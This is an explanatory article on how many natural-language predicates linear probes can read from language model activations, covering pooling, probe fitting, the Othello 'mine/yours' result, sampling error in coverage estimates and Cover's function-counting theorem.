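# What fraction of natural-language predicates can be read linearly from language model activations

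## What does it mean to read a property from activations with a linear probe?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. In doing so, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text's subject, language and tone. Much of this information can be read with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in a list by a fixed weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a cut-off. A linear probe can often tell whether a text is in French, or whether a restaurant review is favourable. Nobody yet knows what share of the properties that people can state in words can be read this way, and the answer depends on details of the procedure.

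### From text to activations

A model cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, called its embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and 48 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

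An activation is the state of that running total for one token at one layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. In models of this size, an activation has several thousand entries. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 activations, so an experimenter has to choose which to read.

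### One vector for a whole text

A predicate such as "is a complaint" is true or false of a whole text, but each activation vector belongs to a single token. Researchers therefore use pooling, which combines the token vectors, or the scores computed from them, into a single vector or score.

The most common choice is to use only the last token's activation. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last activation can draw on the entire text, and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats it as a summary for this reason. Which token counts as last can matter. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied short true and false statements and read the activation over the closing punctuation mark. When they read it over the final word instead, the main patterns in the data sometimes reflected the word itself. For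 example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

Another option is to average over all tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) scores every token and averages the scores. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. Averaging treats all tokens alike, so it dilutes a property that shows in only two or three words. Taking a maximum has the opposite bias, and it can mean either building a new vector from the largest value of each entry across the tokens or scoring each token with the probe and keeping the highest score.

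Rules can also be learned. The attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a weight for each token from its activation and applies a linear classifier to the weighted average. Because the weights depend on the activations, the whole procedure is nonlinear even though the classifier is linear.

A probe's score is usually its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive text above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties in three models. The average AUROC was 0.764 for the last token, 0.770 for the mean over tokens, 0.748 for the maximum, and 0.502 for the first token, which has no text before it. On properties of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by a wider margin, 0.04 to 0.11.

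No rule for choosing or combining tokens is best in every case. Sadeghi and Becker found that averaging over tokens slightly lowered the score for truthfulness and made no significant difference for sentiment, which is spread over a whole review. Keeping only the highest-scoring token lowered the score by between 0.04 and 0.10, but they had fitted the probe only to last tokens. Their result shows that such a probe works poorly at other positions, but it doesn't show how well a probe fitted to all positions would do.

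### Predicates and concept datasets

A predicate is a property stated in words that is true or false of an input text, such as "is about cooking" or "hedges its claims". To test whether a probe can read a predicate, a researcher needs a concept dataset, which is a set of texts labeled by whether the predicate holds. The researcher fits the probe on one part of the dataset and tests it on another. Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment dataset has 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. Marks and Tegmark filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so their statements are nearly the same except for whether they are true.

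The choice of negatives matters as much as the choice of positives. Agarwal's benchmark aims for 700 positive and 700 negative passages per property for training, and 300 of each for testing. It builds the negatives in two ways. For "hedging", they are the positive passages with the hedging words removed or replaced. For "bureaucratic", the positives are texts of US bills and the negatives are Yelp reviews. Probes average 0.94 on "bureaucratic" and 0.41 on "hedging".

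A probe can tell a bill from a customer review by subject alone, so an unknown part of the 0.94 has nothing to do with bureaucratic tone. Agarwal describes the 0.41 as near chance and concludes that the models represent hedging poorly, but a probe with no information should score close to 0.5, and 0.41 is well below that. One possible cause is the pairing of passages. If a hedged passage is in the training set and its near-twin is in the test set, a probe that has partly memorised the passage will give the twin the wrong score.

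### The probe and how to fit it

Write h for the activation, with entries h₁ to h_d. A linear probe has one weight per entry, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. Its score is

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

and it classifies the text as positive when the score is above zero. (One can equally leave out b and compare w·h with the threshold −b.) The vector w is the probe's direction. Geometrically, the probe cuts the space of activations in two with a flat surface at right angles to w.

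The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio fitted a many-class version of the same formula, softmax(Wh + b), at each layer without changing the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at different points. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block they list.

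That fall reflects a change in the form of the information, because a later layer computes its output from earlier ones and cannot contain anything about the image that they lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the same file. The dump holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to react. A linear probe therefore tests whether information is present in a form that a linear function can read, so a poor score does not show that the information is missing.

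Researchers mostly find w in one of two ways. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusts w and b to make the labels of the training texts as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The search can't get stuck at a worse solution, because every local optimum is also a global one. The difference of means requires no search. It subtracts the average activation of the negative texts from the average activation of the positive texts, so w = μ₊ − μ₋. Researchers can then choose b so that the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages.

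In Agarwal's benchmark, the simpler method, difference of means, did about as well as logistic regression, averaging 0.737 across all properties and pooling rules compared with 0.731. The two methods can still give quite different directions.

### Six texts worked by hand

Suppose activations had only two entries, and six texts produced the invented values below. In each group, longer texts have larger entries. Text length here represents the many things besides the predicate that affect an activation.

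| Text | About cooking? | h | Score with w = (2, 2) | Score with w = (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry the onions. | yes | (2, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| Whisk the eggs until they foam. | yes | (4, 3) | 14 | 2 |
| Knead the dough, let it rest for an hour, then bake it. | yes | (6, 4) | 20 | 2 |
| The train left. | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The court rejected the appeal. | no | (2, 1) | 6 | 0 |
| The river rose for three days and flooded the old town. | no | (4, 2) | 12 | 0 |

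The cooking texts average (4, 3) and the others (2, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 2). The first score in the table is then 2h₁ + 2h₂. To get the AUROC, compare each positive text with each negative one, nine pairs in all. The scores 14 and 20 beat all three negatives, which makes six wins. The score 8 beats 0 and 6 but loses to 12, which makes two more. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

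The halfway point between the two averages is (3, 2), which scores 10. With the cut there, the probe misclassifies the onions and the river, so its accuracy is four out of six. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on where the cut lies, so the two can differ greatly for the same direction.

The last column shows a better direction, w = (−1, 2), which gives every cooking text a score of 2 and every other text a score of 0, for an AUROC of 1. Length doesn't affect these scores, because adding (2, 1) to an activation adds 0 to its score. Logistic regression tends towards this direction as the penalty on large weights shrinks. The difference of means also moves towards it when corrected for the scatter of activations within each group. Sadeghi and Becker vary the amount of this correction step by step, and the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment in their real data also used some of this correction.

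Marks and Tegmark interpret such cases differently. If being about cooking shifts a text's activation by (2, 2), then the difference of means recovers that shift, while logistic regression finds a different direction that separates the texts better. They recommend the plain difference of means for finding the property's direction, and the corrected version for classifying new texts from the same source.

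All of these scores come from the same texts used to fit the direction, so they are weak evidence. Real activations have thousands of entries, while real concept datasets often have only hundreds of texts, so a probe can fit almost any labels. It therefore has to be tested on texts it has not seen. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) defines a property as linearly represented at a given place in a given model, for a given distribution of texts, if some W and b keep the average error of Wh + b within a stated tolerance. Similarly, a predicate is linearly readable when a probe reaches a stated score on unseen texts for a stated model, layer and dataset. This definition does not settle which predicates the fraction should cover.

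### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that such directions might exist for meanings in general goes back to word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the vectors a small language model had learned for single words. They found that the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so King − Man + Woman gives a vector close to Queen. They used the same arithmetic to answer 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" ("returned"), each time choosing the vocabulary word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. Their best vectors gave the correct word in 39.6% of cases, while random guessing would be right in a small fraction of one percent. Accuracy was 62% for verbs and 24% for adjectives.

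Even then, the success rate depended on which list of analogies was used. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had a reported success rate of 75% on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to the inner layers of networks and made it popular. They proposed that networks represent features of the input as directions, reasoning that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of what it receives, so the next layer can access a feature with its own direction in a single step. Lee and colleagues found two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

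In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished two forms of the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. The strong form says this is true of all the features a network uses, and the weak form says it is true of some. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form was probably false, and later wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. Researchers have found exceptions to the strong form, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle.

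The weak form has the opposite problem, because hardly any finding could refute it. Lee and colleagues note that its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". Neither form specifies a fraction, so refuting "all" with one good exception or establishing "some" with one good example doesn't help predict whether a given predicate will be readable.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

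*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". For measuring a fraction, it is most important to distinguish three claims: that a linear probe can read a property, that the activation is a sum of concept directions, and that the model uses the direction.

In Elhage and colleagues' formula, a text whose features have strengths x₁, x₂ and so on has the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that a linear probe cannot always read every feature from such a sum. For example, suppose an activation has a single entry, to which "is a question" adds 1 and "mentions a dog" adds 2. A text with neither feature gives 0, one that is only a question gives 1, one that only mentions a dog gives 2, and one with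 both gives 3. A threshold of 1.5 separates the texts that mention a dog from the rest. No single threshold separates the questions, at 1 and 3, from the other texts, at 0 and 2, although anyone who knows the rule can work out from the value whether the text is a question.

A successful linear probe also doesn't show that the activations are sums of feature vectors. The probe only requires a hyperplane that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and one can exist even when the points on either side lie on a curved surface.

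Even when a feature has both a direction in the sum and a probe that reads it, the two directions can differ. Garg and colleagues describe "cat" and "happy" features whose directions are not at right angles. The cat probe works perfectly as long as it is at right angles to the happy direction, so it can't point along the cat direction. The cooking example had the same structure, with length in place of happiness.

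Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the claim about sums. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE as a small network with two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. The second, the decoder, holds one direction for each number. It multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results. Training uses no labels and pushes the sum to match the original activation while keeping the nonzero numbers few.

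A probe starts from a predicate and looks for a direction, whereas an SAE produces a dictionary of directions, sometimes millions of them, which a person or another model then has to describe in words. The dictionary may lack the predicate one wants. SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats did. The SAE's sum of directions also only approximates the original activations. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-entry SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

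The claim about use concerns what the model does with a direction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch distinguish measuring a concept with a probe from intervening on it by changing the activation along a direction and watching the output. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a property is generally not the one that changes the model's behaviour most.

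The share of predicates that are linearly readable depends only on the first claim. A predicate counts towards this share if a probe classifies unseen texts accurately enough, even if the model doesn't use the property or no SAE has a feature for it.

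## What would the fraction be a fraction of?

A statement such as "70% of predicates are linearly readable" means nothing without a rule for choosing the predicates. Call that rule P. It is a probability distribution over predicates, and the simplest kind is a finite list whose entries all have equal weight. For each predicate p, let s(p) be the AUROC of the best linear probe on unseen texts, for a stated model, layer and concept dataset. Coverage at a threshold t is the probability that a predicate drawn from P scores at least t:

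coverage(t) = Pr[s(p) ≥ t], with p drawn from P.

To estimate the fraction, a researcher draws n predicates, builds a concept dataset for each, fits the probes and divides the number that reach t by n. The best probe for each predicate must be chosen without looking at the test texts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for 113 classification datasets. They chose settings such as the penalty on large weights by the score on separate validation texts, then scored the chosen probe on the test texts.

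### Threshold, layer, test texts and baseline

The choice of threshold alone can double the fraction. Of the 17 properties in Agarwal's benchmark, six average above 0.90, six lie between 0.70 and 0.90, and five are near or below 0.5. The fraction is therefore 35% at a threshold of 0.90 and 71% at 0.70.

Coverage similarly depends on the layer. Suppose a probe can read each of three predicates at only one layer, and that layer differs for each predicate. Coverage is then one third at any of those layers, but 100% if each predicate is read at its best layer. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for every dataset, because their ordinary probes did best there on average. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, fitted probes at every layer. Taking the highest of many scores also favors layers that scored well by chance, unless the layer is chosen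 on separate texts.

Chance can shift a probe's score considerably when the test set is small. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, used about 72 test texts per concept. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.90, its measured AUROC on 36 positive and 36 negative texts has a standard error of about 0.04, so a score of 0.86 or 0.94 would be unsurprising.

A probe's score also depends on which negatives it is tested on. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a ten-concept subset of AxBench in which each concept has 36 positive texts, 36 random negatives and between two and eight hard negatives (about five on average), which use a related word in a different sense. With five hard negatives, a probe that ranked all five above every positive text would have missed the distinction completely and would score 0 on the hard negatives alone. It could still score 36/41, or 0.88,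 on the full set by ranking every positive text above every random negative.

Finally, a researcher may count only the predicates whose probe beats a baseline, such as a classifier that sees only word counts, by a stated margin. Texts that contain the word "court" can be found without a language model, and in AxBench a word-count classifier averages 0.91, against 0.94 for the best linear methods. This measure is stricter, but it also measures something different, because it excludes predicates that a probe reads well if a word count reads them equally well.

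### Infinitely many predicates and no natural weights

Lee and colleagues define linearity for one feature at a time, and they point out that even "gender" can mean different features. Park, Choe and Veitch studied whether "king" leads to "queen", while Templeton and colleagues studied gender bias in sentences about a nurse, and a result for one need not hold for the other. Coverage fixes the model and the location and lets the feature vary along with its dataset. It therefore needs a weight for each feature, which Lee and colleagues' definition doesn't supply.

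Any weighting P has to favour some predicates over others. There are infinitely many predicates, because one can always add another clause to a description, and equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity, so they can't be probabilities.

Weighting by description length can give high or low coverage depending on the weights chosen, even though it looks principled. Suppose one-word descriptions share half of the total weight, two-word descriptions a quarter, three-word descriptions an eighth, and so on. Descriptions of four words or fewer then have 94% of the weight. Now suppose instead that every meaningful description of up to ten words has equal weight. If there are 10,000 words to choose from and only one in a hundred makes sense as the next word, each extra word multiplies the number of descriptions by 100, so about 99% of the weight falls on descriptions of exactly ten words.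 If long descriptions are harder to read than short ones, the first scheme will give much higher coverage than the second.

Paraphrases can also distort the fraction. If 60 of 100 predicates on a list are readable, adding 100 rewordings of those 60 raises coverage from 60% to 80%, although the list covers no new properties.

### The lists that researchers use

Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from descriptions of SAE features written by another language model. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives examples such as "references to debugging processes and tools" and "biographical information about a person". Using this list probably raises coverage, because an SAE's encoder reads each feature with a weighted sum and a cut-off, so every entry starts from something already close to linearly readable. Wu and colleagues also say that the descriptions are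 biased towards single tokens and miss high-level abstractions.

The descriptions are sometimes wrong, which weakens this bias. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Testing that description means testing a predicate for which the SAE never had a direction. However, the way Wu and colleagues made their texts pushes the score up. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives, so a probe can improve its score just by distinguishing the two models' outputs.

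The layer also affects which features appear on such a list. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) extracted concepts from two models without labels and then annotated them. The share of purely syntactic concepts stayed fairly high through the first half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the first two thirds of Qwen3-8B. It then shrank as concepts that combine syntax and meaning became more common.

Existing classification datasets are harder to judge. Kantamneni and colleagues had collected theirs for other purposes and included some they expected to be difficult, which lowers coverage. One labels headlines by whether they ran on the front page, which depends on an editor's decision and the other news that day. Accidental clues raise coverage. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and a single SAE feature that responds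 mainly to punctuation reached 0.82. People build datasets only for questions that someone cared about and could label, so most conceivable predicates never appear in one.

WordNet, a database that arranges English word senses in a hierarchy, provides a ready-made list of categories such as "bird" or "vehicle". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes an argument that tests based on such lists may underestimate how much models represent, because models can develop concepts that no existing list contains. But such tests would probably overestimate the share of describable predicates that can be read linearly, because a single word often shows whether a text mentions a bird, and WordNet includes few predicates about a text's tone, argument or intention. Its many obscure categories, such as plant genera, could lower the figure.

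The remaining option is to write new predicates and have a language model produce the texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues chose the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy themselves, "somewhat arbitrarily" in their words. GPT-4o wrote pairs of passages modelled on sentences from old books, one with the concept and one without. The researchers then used a second prompt to relabel every passage and kept only pairs whose two labels differed. This gives clean data but removes many borderline passages, so it probably makes the concepts look easier to read than they would be in ordinary text. If a language model also chose the predicates, it would probably choose familiar ones, with the same effect.

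### Black or white, mine or yours

Even after choosing a subject, a researcher has to choose the words to describe it. The clearest demonstration comes from a network trained on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move traps lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a tile's colour depends on much of the game so far.

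Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves such as "A4", and the network never saw a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it. That network's error rate was still 0.02%.

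Li and colleagues then fitted probes to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, not far from the 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. A two-layer nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy they report for each kind of probe at its worst and best layers.

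| Probe | Labels | Worst layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each tile at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same results for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

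A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied tile, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let s be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m and s have the same sign. If the activation held m and s as two separate entries, a linear probe's score would be am + cs + b, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, a + c + b and −a − c + b, sum to 2b, so 2b must be positive. The scores for the two white cases, a − c + b and −a + c + b, also sum to 2b, so 2b must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions, although a nonlinear probe can combine m and s. This would also explain the 75% ceiling. On average about half the tiles are empty, which a linear probe can recognize, and guessing the colours of the rest gets about half of them right, for a total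 of about three quarters.

At a threshold of 0.90, a list of predicates like "A4 holds a black disc" would have a coverage close to zero, while a list like "A4 holds a disc of the player about to move" would have a coverage close to 100%, even though both lists describe the same board and are tested on the same activations. Coverage also depends on the test positions. On positions where black is about to move, the two predicates mean the same thing, so "A4 holds a black disc" becomes readable.

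Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could read whether the latest move had flipped a tile, a property few people would think to list. They warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model, and say that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They ask whether a network that computed gravity and stored the square of a distance would be representing the distance nonlinearly or its square linearly. This ambiguity doesn't arise for yes-or-no predicates, because a distance exceeds 10 exactly when its square exceeds 100. The Othello problem is harder to remove, and it could well have counterparts in ordinary text. In a transcript of a debate, for example, "the speaker disagrees with the previous speaker" might be readable when "the speaker opposes the bill" is not.

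### Why a probe can fail

In Othello, the colours were in the activations but not in linear form. A nonlinear probe succeeded on the trained network and failed on the one with random weights, where its error stayed above 25%. The comparison with random weights matters because a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the colours from the moves by itself.

When a nonlinear probe also fails, the model may not encode the property at all. Agarwal draws this conclusion about causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation density, reporting that a two-layer probe did no better than a linear one on any of the five. The conclusion is shaky because hedging and several of the others score well below 0.5, and Agarwal says the nonlinear probe overfitted. The paper also contradicts itself by listing legal formality and negation density among the properties that the nonlinear probe read noticeably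 better.

Wrong labels can make a probe score badly however good the activations are. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positives and negatives, and a random share e of each group has the wrong label. A probe that classifies every text correctly then has an expected AUROC of 1 − e. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and the models' majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers found 13%. If those errors were random and equally common in both groups, a perfect probe would score only 0.75, or 0.87 with the lower figure. Many of the sentences that the paper's probe classified as ungrammatical but the dataset labelled grammatical were ungrammatical, so reading a probe's confident "mistakes" is a good way to find wrong labels.

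Too few training texts can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues used only 144 texts per concept, few enough for a probe to fit almost any labels. In Othello, where games are easy to generate, Nanda and colleagues' probes needed about 100,000 training samples to converge. To check for this, researchers can fit the probe on more and more texts and plot its score. If the score is still rising when the texts run out, the failure is only weak evidence about the model. A low measured coverage may therefore partly reflect bad labels or scarce data.

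### A mean score is not a fraction

Most studies that test many predicates report the mean AUROC, which isn't enough to work out the coverage. Here are two invented lists of ten predicates each.

| List | Scores | Mean | Coverage at 0.75 | Coverage at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% |
| B | six at 0.98, four at 0.53 | 0.80 | 60% | 60% |

A mean above the threshold t sets a lower bound on coverage. Coverage is lowest when some predicates score 1 and all the others fall just short of t, which makes it (mean − t)/(1 − t). AxBench's mean of 0.94 therefore guarantees coverage of at least 40% at a threshold of 0.90, though coverage could be as high as 100%. At a threshold of 0.95, which is above the mean, there is no guaranteed minimum.

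Scoring every predicate in a sample still gives only an estimate of coverage for the distribution the sample came from. The standard error of a coverage C estimated from n predicates is √(C(1 − C)/n). If the true coverage is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 predicates and 4.4 with 500. If it is 80%, the margins are 8 and 3.5 points. Even if Agarwal's 17 properties were a random sample, which they are not, a result of 6 out of 17 would be compatible with a true coverage of about 17% to 59%.

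These margins assume independent draws. If 100 predicates consist of 20 groups of five near-synonyms, they carry about as much information as 20 predicates, and the margin at 50% grows to 22 points. A larger sample also doesn't correct errors in the individual scores. Suppose all 500 predicates had a true AUROC of 0.88 and the threshold was 0.90. With 36 positive and 36 negative test texts for each predicate, about 30% would pass by chance, even though the true coverage was zero.

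## How many properties could be read linearly in principle?

A linear probe has a fixed number of weights, so it can divide a large set of texts into positives and negatives in only a limited number of ways. Each such division is a labelling. A set of n texts has 2ⁿ labellings, because each text can be positive or negative, and every predicate corresponds to one labelling.

### Counting the possible cuts

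Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many labellings a flat cut can produce, a result better known from his paper of the following year. For n points in d dimensions and cuts through the origin, the number is

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

The formula holds when the points are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The count does not otherwise depend on where the points are. A probe's constant term can be treated as the weight on an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every activation, so d becomes d + 1 in the formula. General position then means that no d + 1 of the original points lie on the same affine hyperplane.

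*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Cuts can produce C(n, d) labellings of n points. If a cut that produces one of these labellings can pass through the new point, shifting the cut slightly can put the point on either side, so the labelling extends to two labellings of n+1 points. Otherwise it extends to one. Requiring the cut to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, d−1) of the labellings extend to two. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step gives the sum.

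A cut with a constant term can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's four corners. In the two it can't produce, one pair of diagonally opposite corners has one label and the remaining pair has the other. "Holds a black disc" in Othello was a labelling of this kind.

With 4,096 entries, the length of an activation in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the share of labellings within reach falls abruptly.

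| Texts | Share of labellings that a probe can produce |
|---|---|
| up to 4,097 | all |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | exactly half |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2^75,000 |

Most concept datasets are at the top of this table, where a probe on activations in general position could fit random labels as well as the real ones. A perfect score on a training set of this size is therefore no evidence that the model represents the property.

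Cover also asked how far a perfect fit determines the label of a new point. The label is ambiguous if two cuts agree on all the training points but disagree on the new one. If the training labels are chosen at random from the separable labellings, the chance of ambiguity is C(n, d)/C(n, d+1). With 4,096 entries, that chance is 100% for up to 4,096 training texts and 98% for 8,194. It falls to 10% only at about 45,000. Cover notes that in practice points of the same category tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the cut midway between the two groups. The calculation leaves out both of these effects, which help explain how a probe fitted to a few hundred texts can do well on new ones.

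Real activations may not be in general position. If they all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, cuts through the origin could produce only half of the labellings of 200 texts, however many entries the vectors had. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to data made up of several low-dimensional parts. For such data, half of the labellings become impossible when the number of points reaches twice the number of dimensions spanned by the part that spans the fewest. A part that curves through many directions spans more dimensions than a flat one and allows more labellings.

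Some measurements suggest that activations vary along few dimensions. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared activations from 256 logic problems at matching points in the model's written reasoning, and two estimates of their dimensionality were around ten. But such estimates mostly reflect the larger variations, and a probe can also use small ones.

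### Why natural predicates are different

Almost all labellings of 100,000 texts follow no pattern, and the shortest description of one is more or less a list of the texts. Nobody would call that a property, so the bottom row of the table doesn't show that most predicates are unreadable. If each extra word multiplies the number of meaningful descriptions by 100, there are about 10^20 (or 2^66) descriptions of ten words, while a probe can produce about 2^24,660 labellings of the 100,000 texts. The probe's labellings could include all of the ten-word predicates or none of them.

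Natural predicates also differ from random labellings in ways that should make them easier to separate. For example, many are true of only a few texts in a large collection. Researchers have studied this case closely in document search, where an embedding model represents each document and each query as a vector, and the search returns the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector. With the documents fixed, the query vector serves as a probe's direction, and the returned documents are the positives.

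Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions it takes for every set of r documents out of n to come top for some query. They use vectors of length 1 and require the lowest score inside the set to exceed the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Two queries that return different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, because each has to favour a document that the other ranks lower. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Since there are (n choose r) sets,

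d ≥ log(n choose r) / log(1 + 1/γ).

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, this gives at least 12 dimensions for pairs and 52 for sets of ten. For sets of 1,000 out of ten million, it gives 4,257, more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in common research use.

These figures depend heavily on the margin γ. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that 2r + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents if the margin can be arbitrarily small. For example, if 1,000 documents are evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. But that document scores only 0.00002 higher than its neighbours, which is too small a gap to be useful on new texts.

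Bangachev and colleagues also show that the best margin for sets of r documents is about 1/(2√r), however many dimensions there are. For r = 100 that is 0.05, so a margin of 0.1 is impossible for sets of 100 or 1,000, and the 4,257 dimensions above would not be enough. At the best achievable margin, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to r log(n/r). This grows slowly with n, which helps to explain why vectors of about 1,000 entries can work for collections of billions of documents.

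The packing argument also applies to Cover's problem. Suppose all activations have length 1, and a cut through the origin must give every positive a score of at least 0.1 and every negative a score of at most −0.1. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 11^4,096 labellings, or about 2^14,170, can meet this condition, no matter how many texts there are. That is far fewer than Cover's count for 100,000 texts, but still far more than the number of ten-word descriptions.

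Weller and colleagues tested real embedding models on a dataset called LIMIT, in which each document lists things a person likes and each query asks who likes one particular thing. The small version has 46 documents, and almost every pair is the answer to some query. The best model found less than 60% of the right documents in its top two results. But Weller and colleagues could solve the task with only 12 dimensions when they adjusted the vectors directly, without using any text.

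A shortage of dimensions therefore can't explain these failures. If the 46 document vectors are in general position, then in a model with 1,024 or more dimensions, any pair can be separated from the rest by some direction. The model has trouble computing that direction from the words of the query. Researchers fit a probe's direction to labelled texts instead, so poor results on LIMIT provide little evidence about linear readability.

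### Labelling whole categories

Unlike random labellings, predicates also tend to hold for whole groups of similar texts. Manifold capacity, a measure from computational neuroscience, accounts for this by giving every member of a category the same label. Researchers randomly assign one of two labels to each of P categories. They then find the number of dimensions N at which a hyperplane can separate the two labels in half of these assignments. The capacity is P/N.

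By Cover's count, the capacity would be 2 if every category shrank to a single point. If each category instead had 50 members with nothing in common, separating half of the assignments would take 25 dimensions per category, so the capacity would be 1/25, or 0.04.

Capacity is related to coverage when the listed predicates are combinations of categories. With the categories joy, sadness, fear, anger and surprise, the assignments correspond to predicates such as "expresses joy or fear". If capacity is high, a probe can read many of these predicates even after the activations have lost most of their dimensions.

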